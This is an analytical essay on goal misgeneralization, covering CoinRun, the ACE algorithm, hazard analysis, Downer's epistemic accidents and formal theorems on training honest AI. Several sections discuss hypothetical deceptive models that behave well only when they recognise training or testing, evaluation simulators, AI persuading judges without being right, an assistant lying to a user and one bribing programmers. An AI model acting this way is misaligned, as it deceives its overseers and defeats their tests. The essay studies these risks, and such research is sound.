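Diversification is meant to create the disagreement that ordinary ensembles may lack. The developer trains models to fit the same training data using different features, then picks the right model, instead of hoping that random seeds lead to different goals. *CoinRun* reports an agent that applies this idea using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI wrote the paper with three researchers from other institutions. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

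The ACE agent first trained on standard levels, where it learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which candidate was correct, a choice that provides one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

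In tests on 50,000 further levels, the ACE agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for a baseline that moves right with random jumps. It also turned back for coins it had passed. A "prudent" version, which never asked a person and instead maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, got 65.42%. The paper calls the ACE agent's result a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, which is accurate when measured by the gain over the baseline, but the ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison includes no agent trained on moved-coin levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from a lack of skill.

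The paper also claims that ACE uses no new reward information in the new levels. That holds for the prudent version, but a person who chooses between two rewards supplies one bit of information about the reward. The person would have to make more choices if many goals fitted the training data, and can choose the intended goal only if the algorithm has included it among the candidates.

ACE avoids the main difficulty with testing, because nobody has to guess in advance that the agent might learn to move right. But it needs images from levels where the coin has moved, and a developer may not have any until the agent is in use. In CoinRun, an agent can explore 50 levels while its goal is still unsettled and do no harm. The developer of a self-driving car would have to collect the equivalent images with a person at the wheel.

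## Would a careful developer have known what to vary?

Moving the coin in a few levels would have prevented the CoinRun failure, or at least exposed it, but a developer had to think of moving it. The case against the strong form works only if the developer did every step well. Whether they did depends on what people knew before the 2021 experiments and what a competent search would have added.

### Who put the coin at the end?

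The makers of CoinRun had fixed the coin's position three years before Langosco's group used the game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote that the task is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". OpenAI's announcement of the game, which has the same title, repeats the phrase. The phrase mentions both the coin and the end of the level, and nothing in the game as they built it required anyone to say which mattered.

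Putting the coin at the far end suited the purpose of CoinRun's makers. Researchers at the time usually trained and tested agents on the same levels, so a high score could come from memory. CoinRun offered an almost unlimited supply of new levels, and the gap between an agent's scores on familiar and new levels measured how much it had memorized. That measurement requires both sets of levels to come from the same generator. If the makers had moved the coin only in the test levels, a low score could have meant either memorization or a wrong goal. They also wanted a game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog* that existing algorithms could master, and a coin at the far end works as a finish line.

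The developers also took care over generalization in the sense they had in mind, which was performance on new levels. They tried hiding random rectangles of the picture, replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones, and changing the network in several ways, and most of these changes improved scores on new levels. They also trained agents on an unlimited supply of levels. Each of those agents saw about 2 million different levels, but the coin was on the far right in all of them.

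Two things in the same paper might have made someone wonder about the coin. One is a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random so that the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. The makers could therefore place coins at random, and did so when they wanted a harder game. The other is a study, mentioned in the paper's survey of earlier work, in which agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generators had made their training levels. This implies that an agent can pick up regularities in a generator's levels, though it falls short of a warning that the agent might learn the wrong goal.

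### What did early users notice?

When Cobbe and colleagues included CoinRun in Procgen in 2019, they wrote that the generators usually place objects at random among the valid positions, with occasional exceptions for particular games. The CoinRun coin was an exception, as was the mushroom at the end of each level in the game Ninja. Their description of CoinRun doesn't list the coin's position among the things that vary. They also wrote, correctly, that an agent must learn a policy "that is robust across all axes of variation", but such a policy may not be robust to changes in anything the generator keeps fixed.

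One score in their appendix is a weak clue that the coin had a fixed place. To find out what score an agent could get trivially, they trained a policy that could not see the screen. It averaged 5 points out of 10 in CoinRun, which means it got the coin in about half the levels. But a blind policy did nearly as well in Maze (4 points on the hard setting, 5 on the easy one), where the cheese moves around, and much worse on the hard setting of Ninja (2 points), where the mushroom does not. The score seems to reflect how easily an agent can blunder into the goal more than whether the goal has a fixed place.

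Later users mostly took the coin's position as given. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions a golden coin at the end of the level as the only source of reward, then moves directly to comparing training methods. The position hardly matters for such a comparison, because an agent that reaches the end of a standard level gets the coin whatever its goal is.

*Understanding RL Vision* came much closer to identifying what to vary. It studied what a CoinRun network responds to, and one of its authors, Jacob Hilton, had helped make Procgen. Hilton and his coauthors wrote that only the layout of the levels was random. They suspected that an agent could solve the game with "simple visual shortcuts", meaning small patterns of pixels that would behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. They also pointed out that a coin and a long wall always appear together, but they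 treated this as a difficulty in interpreting the network, not as a reason to move the coin.

The researchers already knew the fact that could have shown them their agent had the wrong goal, and one more question would have led them to test it with an experiment. But that question was probably less obvious then than it looks now, if experts who knew the generator and were thinking hard about the network did not ask it.

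### The warnings before 2021

Image recognition researchers had been asking almost the same question. They had shown that networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, such as the surgeons' ink that the skin-lesion network relied on. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on shortcuts by Geirhos and others to support their expectation that agents will prefer proxies with simpler features. A developer who knew this work had good reason to ask what else in CoinRun predicted the reward.

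In AI safety the warnings were more specific. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, started a long discussion of how a model could pursue a different objective even when its reward was perfect. The same year, Matthew Barnett proposed the Keys and Chests game in a post whose title calls it a simple environment for showing this kind of misalignment. Langosco and colleagues credit a 2020 piece by Hubinger with the idea for the maze where the cheese is always in the corner. In announcing their results in June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco wrote that the problem "may already seem obvious to many in this community". Rohin Shah replied that he was glad someone had finally run the experiments.

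So people predicted two of the four failures before anyone produced them. This supports the strong form, though perhaps less than it seems to. Barnett and Hubinger started with a proxy and designed levels around it, whereas a developer starts with levels and has to work out which proxies they contain. That is harder, because nothing in the levels shows which regularities an agent will learn to rely on. Still, Hubinger's idea was about a reward in a fixed place, which CoinRun has, so anyone who knew both could have made the connection. A small group at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme, did so once they looked for examples.

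The people who knew the safety literature and the people who used CoinRun were largely different. jbkjr and Langosco said they hoped to convince researchers in the wider machine-learning community that such failures exist, which suggests that the community did not already believe it. Turner found organizations that had ignored complaints from outsiders, but a post on a specialist forum is much easier to miss than a complaint, and it is not clear that a developer in 2019 was at fault for overlooking one.

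### Would a hazard analysis have found it?

A defender can reply that developers should not have to depend on reading the right forum, because safety engineers have systematic ways of looking for hazards that nobody has met yet. The method built on STAMP is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and it goes roughly like this:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
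2. They draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. For each action they ask whether it could create a hazard if the controller omits it, if the controller takes it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. They ask why a controller might nevertheless act that way, looking in particular for missing feedback and false beliefs.

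The following illustrates how this might go for CoinRun, though no developer carried out this analysis. The loss is that a deployed agent uses its skills to pursue something other than coins. The controller is the development team, the action is its choice of training levels, and the feedback is the training score. The hazard is that the team relies on a score that looks the same whether the agent seeks the coin or something else.

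| How the choice of levels could be unsafe | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The team omits something | No training level makes an agent with another goal score worse |
| The team supplies something harmful | In every level, some other feature accompanies the reward |
| Wrong time or order | The agent meets levels that separate the goals only after release |
| Wrong duration | Episodes end before the situation changes, so the agent never learns to change with it |

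The last row describes Monster Gridworld, where agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed. An analyst working through the questions would have a fair chance of asking what happens after step 25.

The fourth step is the most useful one for CoinRun. In it, the analysts explain why a competent team would choose such levels. The team believes that a high score means the agent has learned to pursue the coin, and nothing it observes contradicts this, including its tests on new levels. The analysts would then write down a requirement, for example that the team must not release an agent until it has some measurement that would come out differently if the agent had learned another goal. This requirement helps because a team that has it knows that its 99% score does not establish which goal the agent has learned.

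But the requirement does not mention coins or positions, so to satisfy it someone has to turn "some other feature accompanies the reward" into a list of actual features. In CoinRun, most analysts would probably list the coin's position, because the reward depends only on the coin, which has few properties, and the game's published description makes it easy to see that the coin's position never varies. There is no such description for a car or a language model.

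The list for CoinRun would also include that there is only one coin, that the agent always starts on the left, and that a wall always stands next to the coin. An analyst could reasonably write down all of these, but would be much less likely to write down that yellow on a screen is red plus green, which influenced the choices of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, or that a dish occupies six of the network's input grids and the cheese only one. An analyst using STPA would therefore almost certainly have named the general danger and probably the coin's position, but would probably have missed how the network receives colours and objects.

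Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows the answer, which makes the method look better than it is. A fairer trial would give analysts the description of an unfamiliar game in which agents are known to fail, without telling them how the agents fail, and count how many analysts name the feature responsible. This would take little effort and would test foresight better than any reconstruction of CoinRun can.

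### Flight 243

Downer's idea of an epistemic accident is relevant to cases in which a competent search might still find nothing. He develops it from the accident on Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of aluminium and corroded them, and that fatigue cracks had then spread from the rivets. It called the airline's maintenance programme "deficient". The airline replied that the aircraft had met all the regulator's requirements, and few if any sanctions followed. Downer observes that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and he thinks two engineering beliefs were the more important cause.

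Engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They also believed that metal straps dividing the skin into ten-inch squares would stop a tear, and the design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long. They had not expected a row of tiny, almost invisible cracks between neighbouring rivets to join suddenly into one crack longer than 40 inches.

Boeing had tested both beliefs. It pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design goal, and no major cracks appeared. It also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin tore safely. But the fuselage in the pressure test was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The aircraft that failed was 19 years old, had faulty bonding and had been exposed to salt air throughout its service. The engineers had designed the test around the number of pressure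 cycles because they believed that was what mattered, so the test could not easily show that other things mattered too.

CoinRun closely resembles the Boeing case. Testing an agent on new levels is not an independent check on training, because the generator keeps the coin's position fixed in those levels too, just as Boeing's test fuselage reflected its designers' assumptions about bonding and climate.

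Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, calls this difficulty the problem of relevance. Any number of factors might matter to a test, but testers can control only some of them and have to use their existing beliefs to decide which. His example is a bacterium that a German company had modified to turn plant waste into alcohol. The standard safety tests used sterile soil, and the people who ran them broke no rules. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil, their wheat died within two weeks. The lead researcher later withdrew a claim that the US regulator had formally approved field trials, and how close the bacterium came to release is still disputed.

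Downer says that flight 243 only illustrates his case, which does not depend on it. He argues that if some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. The conclusion is very plausible, but "must" is too strong. In principle, every well-founded belief could have turned out to be true or harmless, so that only badly founded ones caused accidents. That is hard to believe, given how many well-founded beliefs engineers rely on. Still, the argument makes epistemic accidents likely without identifying one, and the strong form is false only if at least one misaligned goal is an epistemic accident.

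The two explanations of Flight 243 can both be right. Maintenance may have been poor, and the belief about cracks may have been false but well founded. A strict defender of the organizational account could blame the accident on maintenance alone. Whether that is fair depends on whether good maintenance, by the standards of 1988, would have found the cracks. On Downer's account, inspectors had little reason to look for that pattern or to be alarmed by it.

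### CoinRun and the five properties

Downer lists five properties of epistemic accidents. They are unforeseeable, more likely in highly innovative systems, and likely to recur. They also challenge the beliefs engineers design by, and they are "heuristic", by which he means people can learn from them.

Recurrence is the feature that CoinRun fits best. A normal accident like Three Mile Island needs a coincidence that may never happen again, but another aircraft of the same type and age as Aloha's would probably have failed in the same way before long. The CoinRun failure recurred with other random seeds, in an agent trained by another team, and in a replication whose *coinrun videos* show randomly selected runs of an agent heading for the end of the level. It would presumably have kept recurring for as long as people trained agents on the standard levels and wanted them to get the coin.

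People also learned from it to vary where the reward is placed. The amount of variation needed differs from game to game, but the general advice is easy to follow. By contrast, people learned little about valves from the Three Mile Island accident.

Innovation also fits, though loosely. The game is simple, but training a network from pixels and rewards was still a fairly new technique, and nobody had the decades of experience with its failures that aircraft engineers have with aluminium's.

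The failure challenged the hope that agents trained on enough different levels would learn the task and not just a way of passing it. But people who had read Hubinger already expected such a failure, apart from details such as how long the maze agents kept relying on the corner.

CoinRun fits worst on the remaining property, foreseeability. Published work had described the general danger by 2019 and a closely related experiment by 2020. CoinRun shares the other four properties with flight 243 to some degree, but this does not make up for the poor fit, because ordinary blunders can have those properties too. A flipped sign in a reward function, for example, will recur until someone corrects it, and people learn from it to check their signs. An accident is epistemic because people had good grounds for the false belief behind it, and recurrence is not evidence that they did.

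### Can any missed feature count as a fault?

This way of judging CoinRun faces a serious objection. Goal misgeneralization can occur only if some situation separates the intended goal from the proxy and training included that situation too rarely or not at all. After any failure, a critic can therefore say that the developer should have trained on that situation more. The critic will always be right that this would have helped, at least with enough examples. If that is sufficient for a process fault, the strong form is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

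Such a theory would also be useless to a developer. It would predict that the agent will go wrong if the team has left out something important, without indicating what.

The best reply is to hold the defender to the standard in the definition, which is what the developer could have known at the time. If that standard has some content, the verdict doesn't depend on who writes the report afterwards. Much of the content can come from dated records that show what the makers wrote about the coin, when Barnett made his proposal, and what *Understanding RL Vision* observed about the wall. A developer can also write down, before training, which features it will vary and why it is leaving the others alone. If a reviewer accepted those reasons as good and a failure then comes from a feature that was left out, anyone who calls it a process fault has to show what was wrong with the reasons.

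Any standard of care also has to consider how many tests a search would take. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer lists 20 features that never change in training. Changing each one separately takes 20 tests. Changing them two at a time takes another 190, which is still practical in a small game. But there are over a million possible combinations of the 20, and nobody would call a team negligent for not trying them all. The coin's position is a single feature, so changing one feature at a time would have found the problem, if the position was on the list.

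This reply still requires judgment. People can disagree about how widely a competent developer reads or how long its list should be, and Downer admits he has no simple rule for telling a blameless accident from a blameworthy one. He also foresees that companies will claim epistemic accidents to escape blame. But courts and professional bodies routinely judge what someone should have known, and the disagreements are at least about evidence. A defender of the strong form who rejects any such standard can protect it from CoinRun only by giving it up as a claim about developers.

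### The verdict depends on the date

A developer who trained on the standard levels in early 2019 could reasonably believe that a high score meant the agent was seeking the coin. The benchmark came from a respected laboratory and was designed to test generalization, the agents did well on levels they had never seen, and nobody had published an example of this kind of failure in a trained agent. Someone could have thought of moving the coin, but it would have taken more than ordinary care. If the resulting agent ran past coins after deployment, it would be fair to call the failure an "epistemic accident".

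By the end of 2020 the question is harder to decide. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* is probably the best real candidate for a counterexample to the strong form, because it learned the wrong goal even though its developers were careful and nobody built it to fail. But Hubinger's maze was already circulating by then, and the researchers had noticed that the coin and the wall always appeared together. They were studying a network and had no plans to use it to collect coins, so it would be harsh to call the missing test a fault. A company about to release the same agent would have had less excuse for omitting the test.

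After June 2021, developers can mostly no longer say they didn't know what to vary. Downer writes that if a future bacterium destroyed crops because regulators had again failed to test it in living soil, that "would not be an Epistemic Accident". The same applies to a developer who wants an agent to collect coins but trains it with every coin in the same place.

Using the old levels is not a fault in itself. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021), published two months after the moved-coin results, calls CoinRun one of the most widely used simulators for measuring generalization. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) still keeps all of the original settings and finds the levels sufficiently diverse. They may well be diverse enough for testing how well a method copes with harder layouts. Using them would become a fault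 if someone took a high score as evidence of which goal the agent has learned.

The date for judging what a developer should have known can also move while a system is in use. Downer suggests that the flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them, which would make the 2011 disaster at least partly an epistemic accident. He adds in a footnote that the defences arguably no longer did by 2011, and that the claim is weaker to the extent that operators should keep up with the science. Similarly, the developer of an agent trained in 2019 and still running in 2022 would have done nothing wrong in training it, but could have retested it in an afternoon once the results were out.

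How much the 2021 results taught is hard to settle, but it seems reasonable to expect a competent developer since then to check the obvious properties of whatever it rewards, such as where it is, what it looks like and how many there are. By that standard, a repeat of CoinRun is a process fault, and probably a repeat of Keys and Chests is too, but a failure caused by how many grids of numbers encode a dish is not. If the lesson were only to move the coin, almost any new failure would count as unforeseen, while a lesson to vary everything that ever goes together with the reward would make every later failure a repeat and leave the strong form untestable again.

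## Which ambiguities could no training process remove?

Even if a developer varies every feature anyone thought of, tests the trained system thoroughly and inspects its network, some wrong goals might still fit all the evidence. The remaining ambiguity has at least four sources: features of the world that never change during training, situations that arise only because the system has become skilled, questions whose answers people cannot check, and systems that behave well because they expect to be corrected. It matters for the strong form which of these no training process could remove, because failing to remove those is not a fault in the process.

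### Features that never change

Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for Alice. In their story, Alice asks for a video call during the pandemic, and the assistant replies that Alice has been missing the curry at a Thai restaurant. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. The assistant in this story already knows that Alice prefers a call, so more information about her would not help.

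Many other features of the world stay fixed during training. For example, clean water is cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Shah and colleagues worry that when such a feature changes, a few AI systems might fail, and their failures might change the world enough to make others fail.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little an agent's behaviour in training can reveal about how it will act when a feature of its environment changes. For example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, two patients in five have good blood pressure. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then treats patients who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug.

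Two causal models fit the training data equally well, because people whose blood pressure is naturally good may differ from the rest in hidden ways, such as fitness. In one model, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. Either model could guide the AI, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice.

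Their Theorem 1 states when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, suppose the feature had its new value in a share $p$ of training cases, and in those cases one decision had an average outcome of $a$ and another an average of $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can be sure that the AI will not choose the second decision only if

$$p\,a - (p\,b + 1 - p) > 0.$$

In the other cases, the observer cannot rule out that the first decision would always have failed and the second always succeeded. In the medical example, $p = 0.4$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so the left side is −0.4. Even if one decision always worked and the other never did, $p$ would have to be more than one half for the inequality to hold. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing with certainty from behaviour in training about a feature that hardly ever varied.

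This is a worst-case result because it allows hidden causes of any kind. It also assumes that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the AI's beliefs about causes. Uncertainty about its goal would add to this.

### Situations that skill creates

The tree-chopping agent in Tree Gridworld learns from everything it has experienced so far, and its own skill determines which boards it experiences. If $n$ trees are standing and there is room for another, a new one appears at each step with probability

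$$r = \max\left(r_{min},\; r_{max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{max})}\right),$$

where $r_{max} = 0.3$, $n_{max} = 10$ and $r_{min}$ is one in a million. With nine trees standing, the probability is about 0.29. With one tree it is still about 0.09, but on an empty board it drops to one in a million. Chopping the last tree is therefore far more costly than chopping any other.

The agent's early experience didn't show this, because at first it rarely chopped anything and the boards usually held ten trees. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the board and measured how readily the agent chopped at each number of trees. Around its first peak in reward, it still chopped when only one to three trees remained, and most boards lost all their trees. Much later, it mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were more.

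A developer who can start some boards nearly empty can easily remove this ambiguity. But if the damage is permanent and no simulator exists, the agent can't learn restraint by experiencing a collapse, so someone has to foresee the collapse.

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical coding assistant whose real goal is to get people to click "merge" on its work. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the assistant learns more about the world, it finds that it can also steal money and bribe the programmers. They consider the story implausible as written, but it shows how a new skill can make the goal of getting merges lead to different behavior from the goal of writing useful code, even if nobody changes the environment.

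### Questions people cannot judge

Sometimes a developer knows which cases would separate two goals but can't score them. For instance, a human engineer may be able to tell whether ordinary code is correct but miss a subtle fault that someone hid on purpose.

Training on cases like these can do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that got feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them without being right more often. The report classifies this as a badly specified goal rather than goal misgeneralization.

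Training only on questions that the evaluators can answer reliably makes every reward correct, but "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would give" then earn the same reward. The two goals differ only on questions the evaluators can't answer reliably, which are the ones people most want an AI's help with.

### Systems that expect correction

Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable AI systems trained for the same task. One does the task as its designers intended. The other, which they call the deceptive model, pursues an unwanted goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so even a correct reward cannot favour either one.

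Adding training levels does not help here the way it did in CoinRun. A level that separates the intended goal from the wrong one works because an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses reward there. The deceptive model would show the intended behaviour in any level it recognized as training, so it would never lose that reward. The CoinRun agent visibly ran past the coin because its behaviour did not depend on whether anyone was testing it.

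The same problem affects testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a system's behaviour depends on some signal that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests can show only that it belongs to the class of systems that behave well when tested. This holds even if the signal is unreliable. It also holds if the system isn't hiding anything, since one that has merely overfitted to the tests would look the same. But the result requires that the system can detect such a signal and is flexible enough to act on it, so it would not apply if developers could make tests indistinguishable from real use.

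Neither argument estimates how likely training is to produce a deceptive model.

### Causal diagrams for an honest agent

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed formal treatment of questions that people cannot judge. They study how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

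They draw the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what influences what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody records it. The developers can therefore reward correct answers about temperature, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. This is why the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

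A change in the environment, such as reports from a hotter country, is a new probability distribution over some of the variables. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from distributions to policies, because a capable weather reporter should answer differently once it learns that the wind gauge has jammed. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution.

A training strategy has three parts:

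- an objective $U$, which may depend only on variables the developers can observe;
- a procedure for collecting data from the available training distributions $\mathcal{S}$;
- an algorithm that takes an initial agent and the data and returns a trained agent.

This definition includes the choice of training levels, so whether the levels belong to the specification makes no difference here.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An agent is truthful if its answers are true, and honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. A football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen took bribes may honestly make a false call. They prove that for almost all environments of a certain simple type, honesty and truthfulness coincide once an agent is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to encourage honesty wherever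 someone can check the truth.

Economists have long known how to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object, but an AI in everyday use usually gets no reward for an honest answer. Its honesty therefore has to carry over from training.

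### The lemma and the theorem

Friedl and colleagues call an environment ambiguous between two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They say that $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for $U$ in training but, under new distributions, is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very bad for $U$.

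Their Lemma 1 concerns a strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the strategy may output an agent that goal-misgeneralizes. To prove this, they take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. The ambiguity makes it optimal for $U$ in training too, so the strategy may output it. But under some distribution outside training, it does very badly by $U$.

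They then add an evaluator, who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an evaluation simulator. What happens depends on the evaluator's mistakes:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1).
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent (Theorem 5.2).

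Theorem 5.2 follows from the lemma. With perfect feedback, an objective that rewards the true answer and one that rewards the evaluator's answer have the same optimal policies in training, but they diverge wherever the evaluator is wrong.

Under the two theorems, a fully capable agent will certainly be dishonest if the training questions include ones the evaluator gets predictably wrong. The developer can leave those questions out, but the agent may still be dishonest about them later.

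### How much does the proof assume?

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state more strongly that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the training feedback is perfect. They omit the condition that the strategy is indifferent, although most of the argument depends on that condition.

They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", the algorithm may output either. But they also define the algorithm as a function, which returns a single agent for a given starting point and dataset, so "may" seems to describe mainly what the developers don't know. On this reading, the theorem amounts to the claim that developers who cannot rule out an evaluation simulator cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, which is close to a tautology. The informative part is the proof that perfect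 feedback leaves the two goals tied.

The abstract's claim follows from that tie only if a strategy that uses only behaviour never favours one agent over another when both behave equally well in training. CoinRun is a reason to doubt this. Two goals earned the same reward there, but training produced the same one of the two across several random seeds. Some other method might produce the intended goal just as reliably, and developers might learn that it does.

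Another assumption is that the evaluator would be wrong somewhere outside training, which is hard to deny of any human evaluator.

The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal agents and exactly tied goals. In Keys and Chests and Monster Gridworld, the wrong goal was slightly worse even in training, so those environments are not ambiguous by this definition, but the agents still learned wrong goals. A developer who removed all the ambiguity the theorem covers could therefore still get an agent with a wrong goal. The theorem behind minimax regret is more realistic in this respect, because it allows for training that falls slightly short of the best return.

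Other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Honesty would probably be harder to ensure if an AI used concepts that its developers lacked, so dropping these assumptions is unlikely to help.

### Is certainty too much to ask?

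Developers can rarely be certain of anything about a trained network, so a proof that they can't be certain it is honest may not worry them much. Shah and colleagues say they have shown only that either goal can result, and that inductive bias will typically make one much more likely. If developers could measure that bias, they might have good reason to expect the intended goal even when the rewards are also consistent with another.

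Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such measurements are possible. Their model describes each maze agent with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, although the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. Suppose an agent has trained on a goal object with features $\phi^{(g)}$. If the ten numbers started at zero and training ran to completion, the value the agent places on another object, with features $\phi'$, is proportional to

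$$\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)} \rVert^{2}}.$$

The matrix $S$, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices, represents the inductive bias. It determines how similar two objects are for the network, and an agent places more value on objects that are more similar to its goal. A model fitted only to agents trained on one goal also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals, one after the other. The study used a single type of network in small mazes, with one random seed per agent, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

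The objection about certainty is therefore strong where developers can test the cases they care about. Brown and Young could estimate $S$ because they could see which object each agent reached. But when nobody can judge an answer, developers can't tell whether the model was being honest or simulating the evaluator.

Researchers could partly resolve the ambiguity by training an AI with an evaluator who knows less than they do, then checking its answers to questions that they can judge but the evaluator can't. Friedl and colleagues call for similar studies of whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Researchers would still have to assume that the same bias holds for questions too hard for them to judge. Even this test is unreliable for a deceptive model, which might behave well during the study too.

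### Does the world favour the intended goal?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a function assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has seen its values on $m$ of them. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit what the learner has seen, and for any unseen input, the same number of these functions give each possible value. This might seem to show that no training process can be relied on in new situations.

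Suppose the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which sends 0 to 0. But the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19 fits the same data and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Because of this equal split, a learner that beats chance on some of these functions must do worse than chance on others.

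Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that this argument weights all functions equally, and nearly all functions have no pattern. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in 500 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, whereas real datasets usually compress a great deal. They also found that language models favoured simple sequences even before training. Learners with this bias can do much better than chance in a world of simple patterns.

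Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the bias's past success cannot by itself justify relying on it, because the same counting applies to sequences of problems. Simplicity also depends on the language the programs are written in, and for any preference there is some code in which the preferred things are short. They recommend favouring programs that are short given all the information the learner already has, rather than concluding that learning is hopeless.

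Goldblum and colleagues seem right that no-free-lunch theorems don't show that wrong goals are unavoidable. But a bias towards simplicity helps only if the intended goal is the simpler one. In CoinRun, it probably worked against the designers, because "move right" is simpler than "find the coin". It is less clear whether the bias would help with honesty. An honest agent needs only its own beliefs, while an evaluation simulator also needs a model of the evaluator. But the simulator can do without beliefs about facts that would never affect the evaluator's answer. Goldblum and colleagues separate the no-free-lunch theorems from failures on unfamiliar inputs, so settling the dispute about those theorems would not settle the one about wrong goals.

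### Feedback from inside the network

Friedl and colleagues limit their claim to strategies that depend on behaviour. They suggest future work on feedback based on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently. A developer who could detect the difference could reject the evaluation simulator, and the training strategy would no longer treat the two agents the same.

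Shah and colleagues think interpretability methods are especially promising against deception, because a deceptive model must know that its designers would object to its behavior, and its network may encode that knowledge. But they warn that training may then produce a model that deceives the interpretability method as well. Even without deception, a developer who found honest reasoning in a network would still have to make sure that nothing else in it could determine the answer. Finding the maze agent's cheese channels, for example, did not rule out its attraction to the corner.

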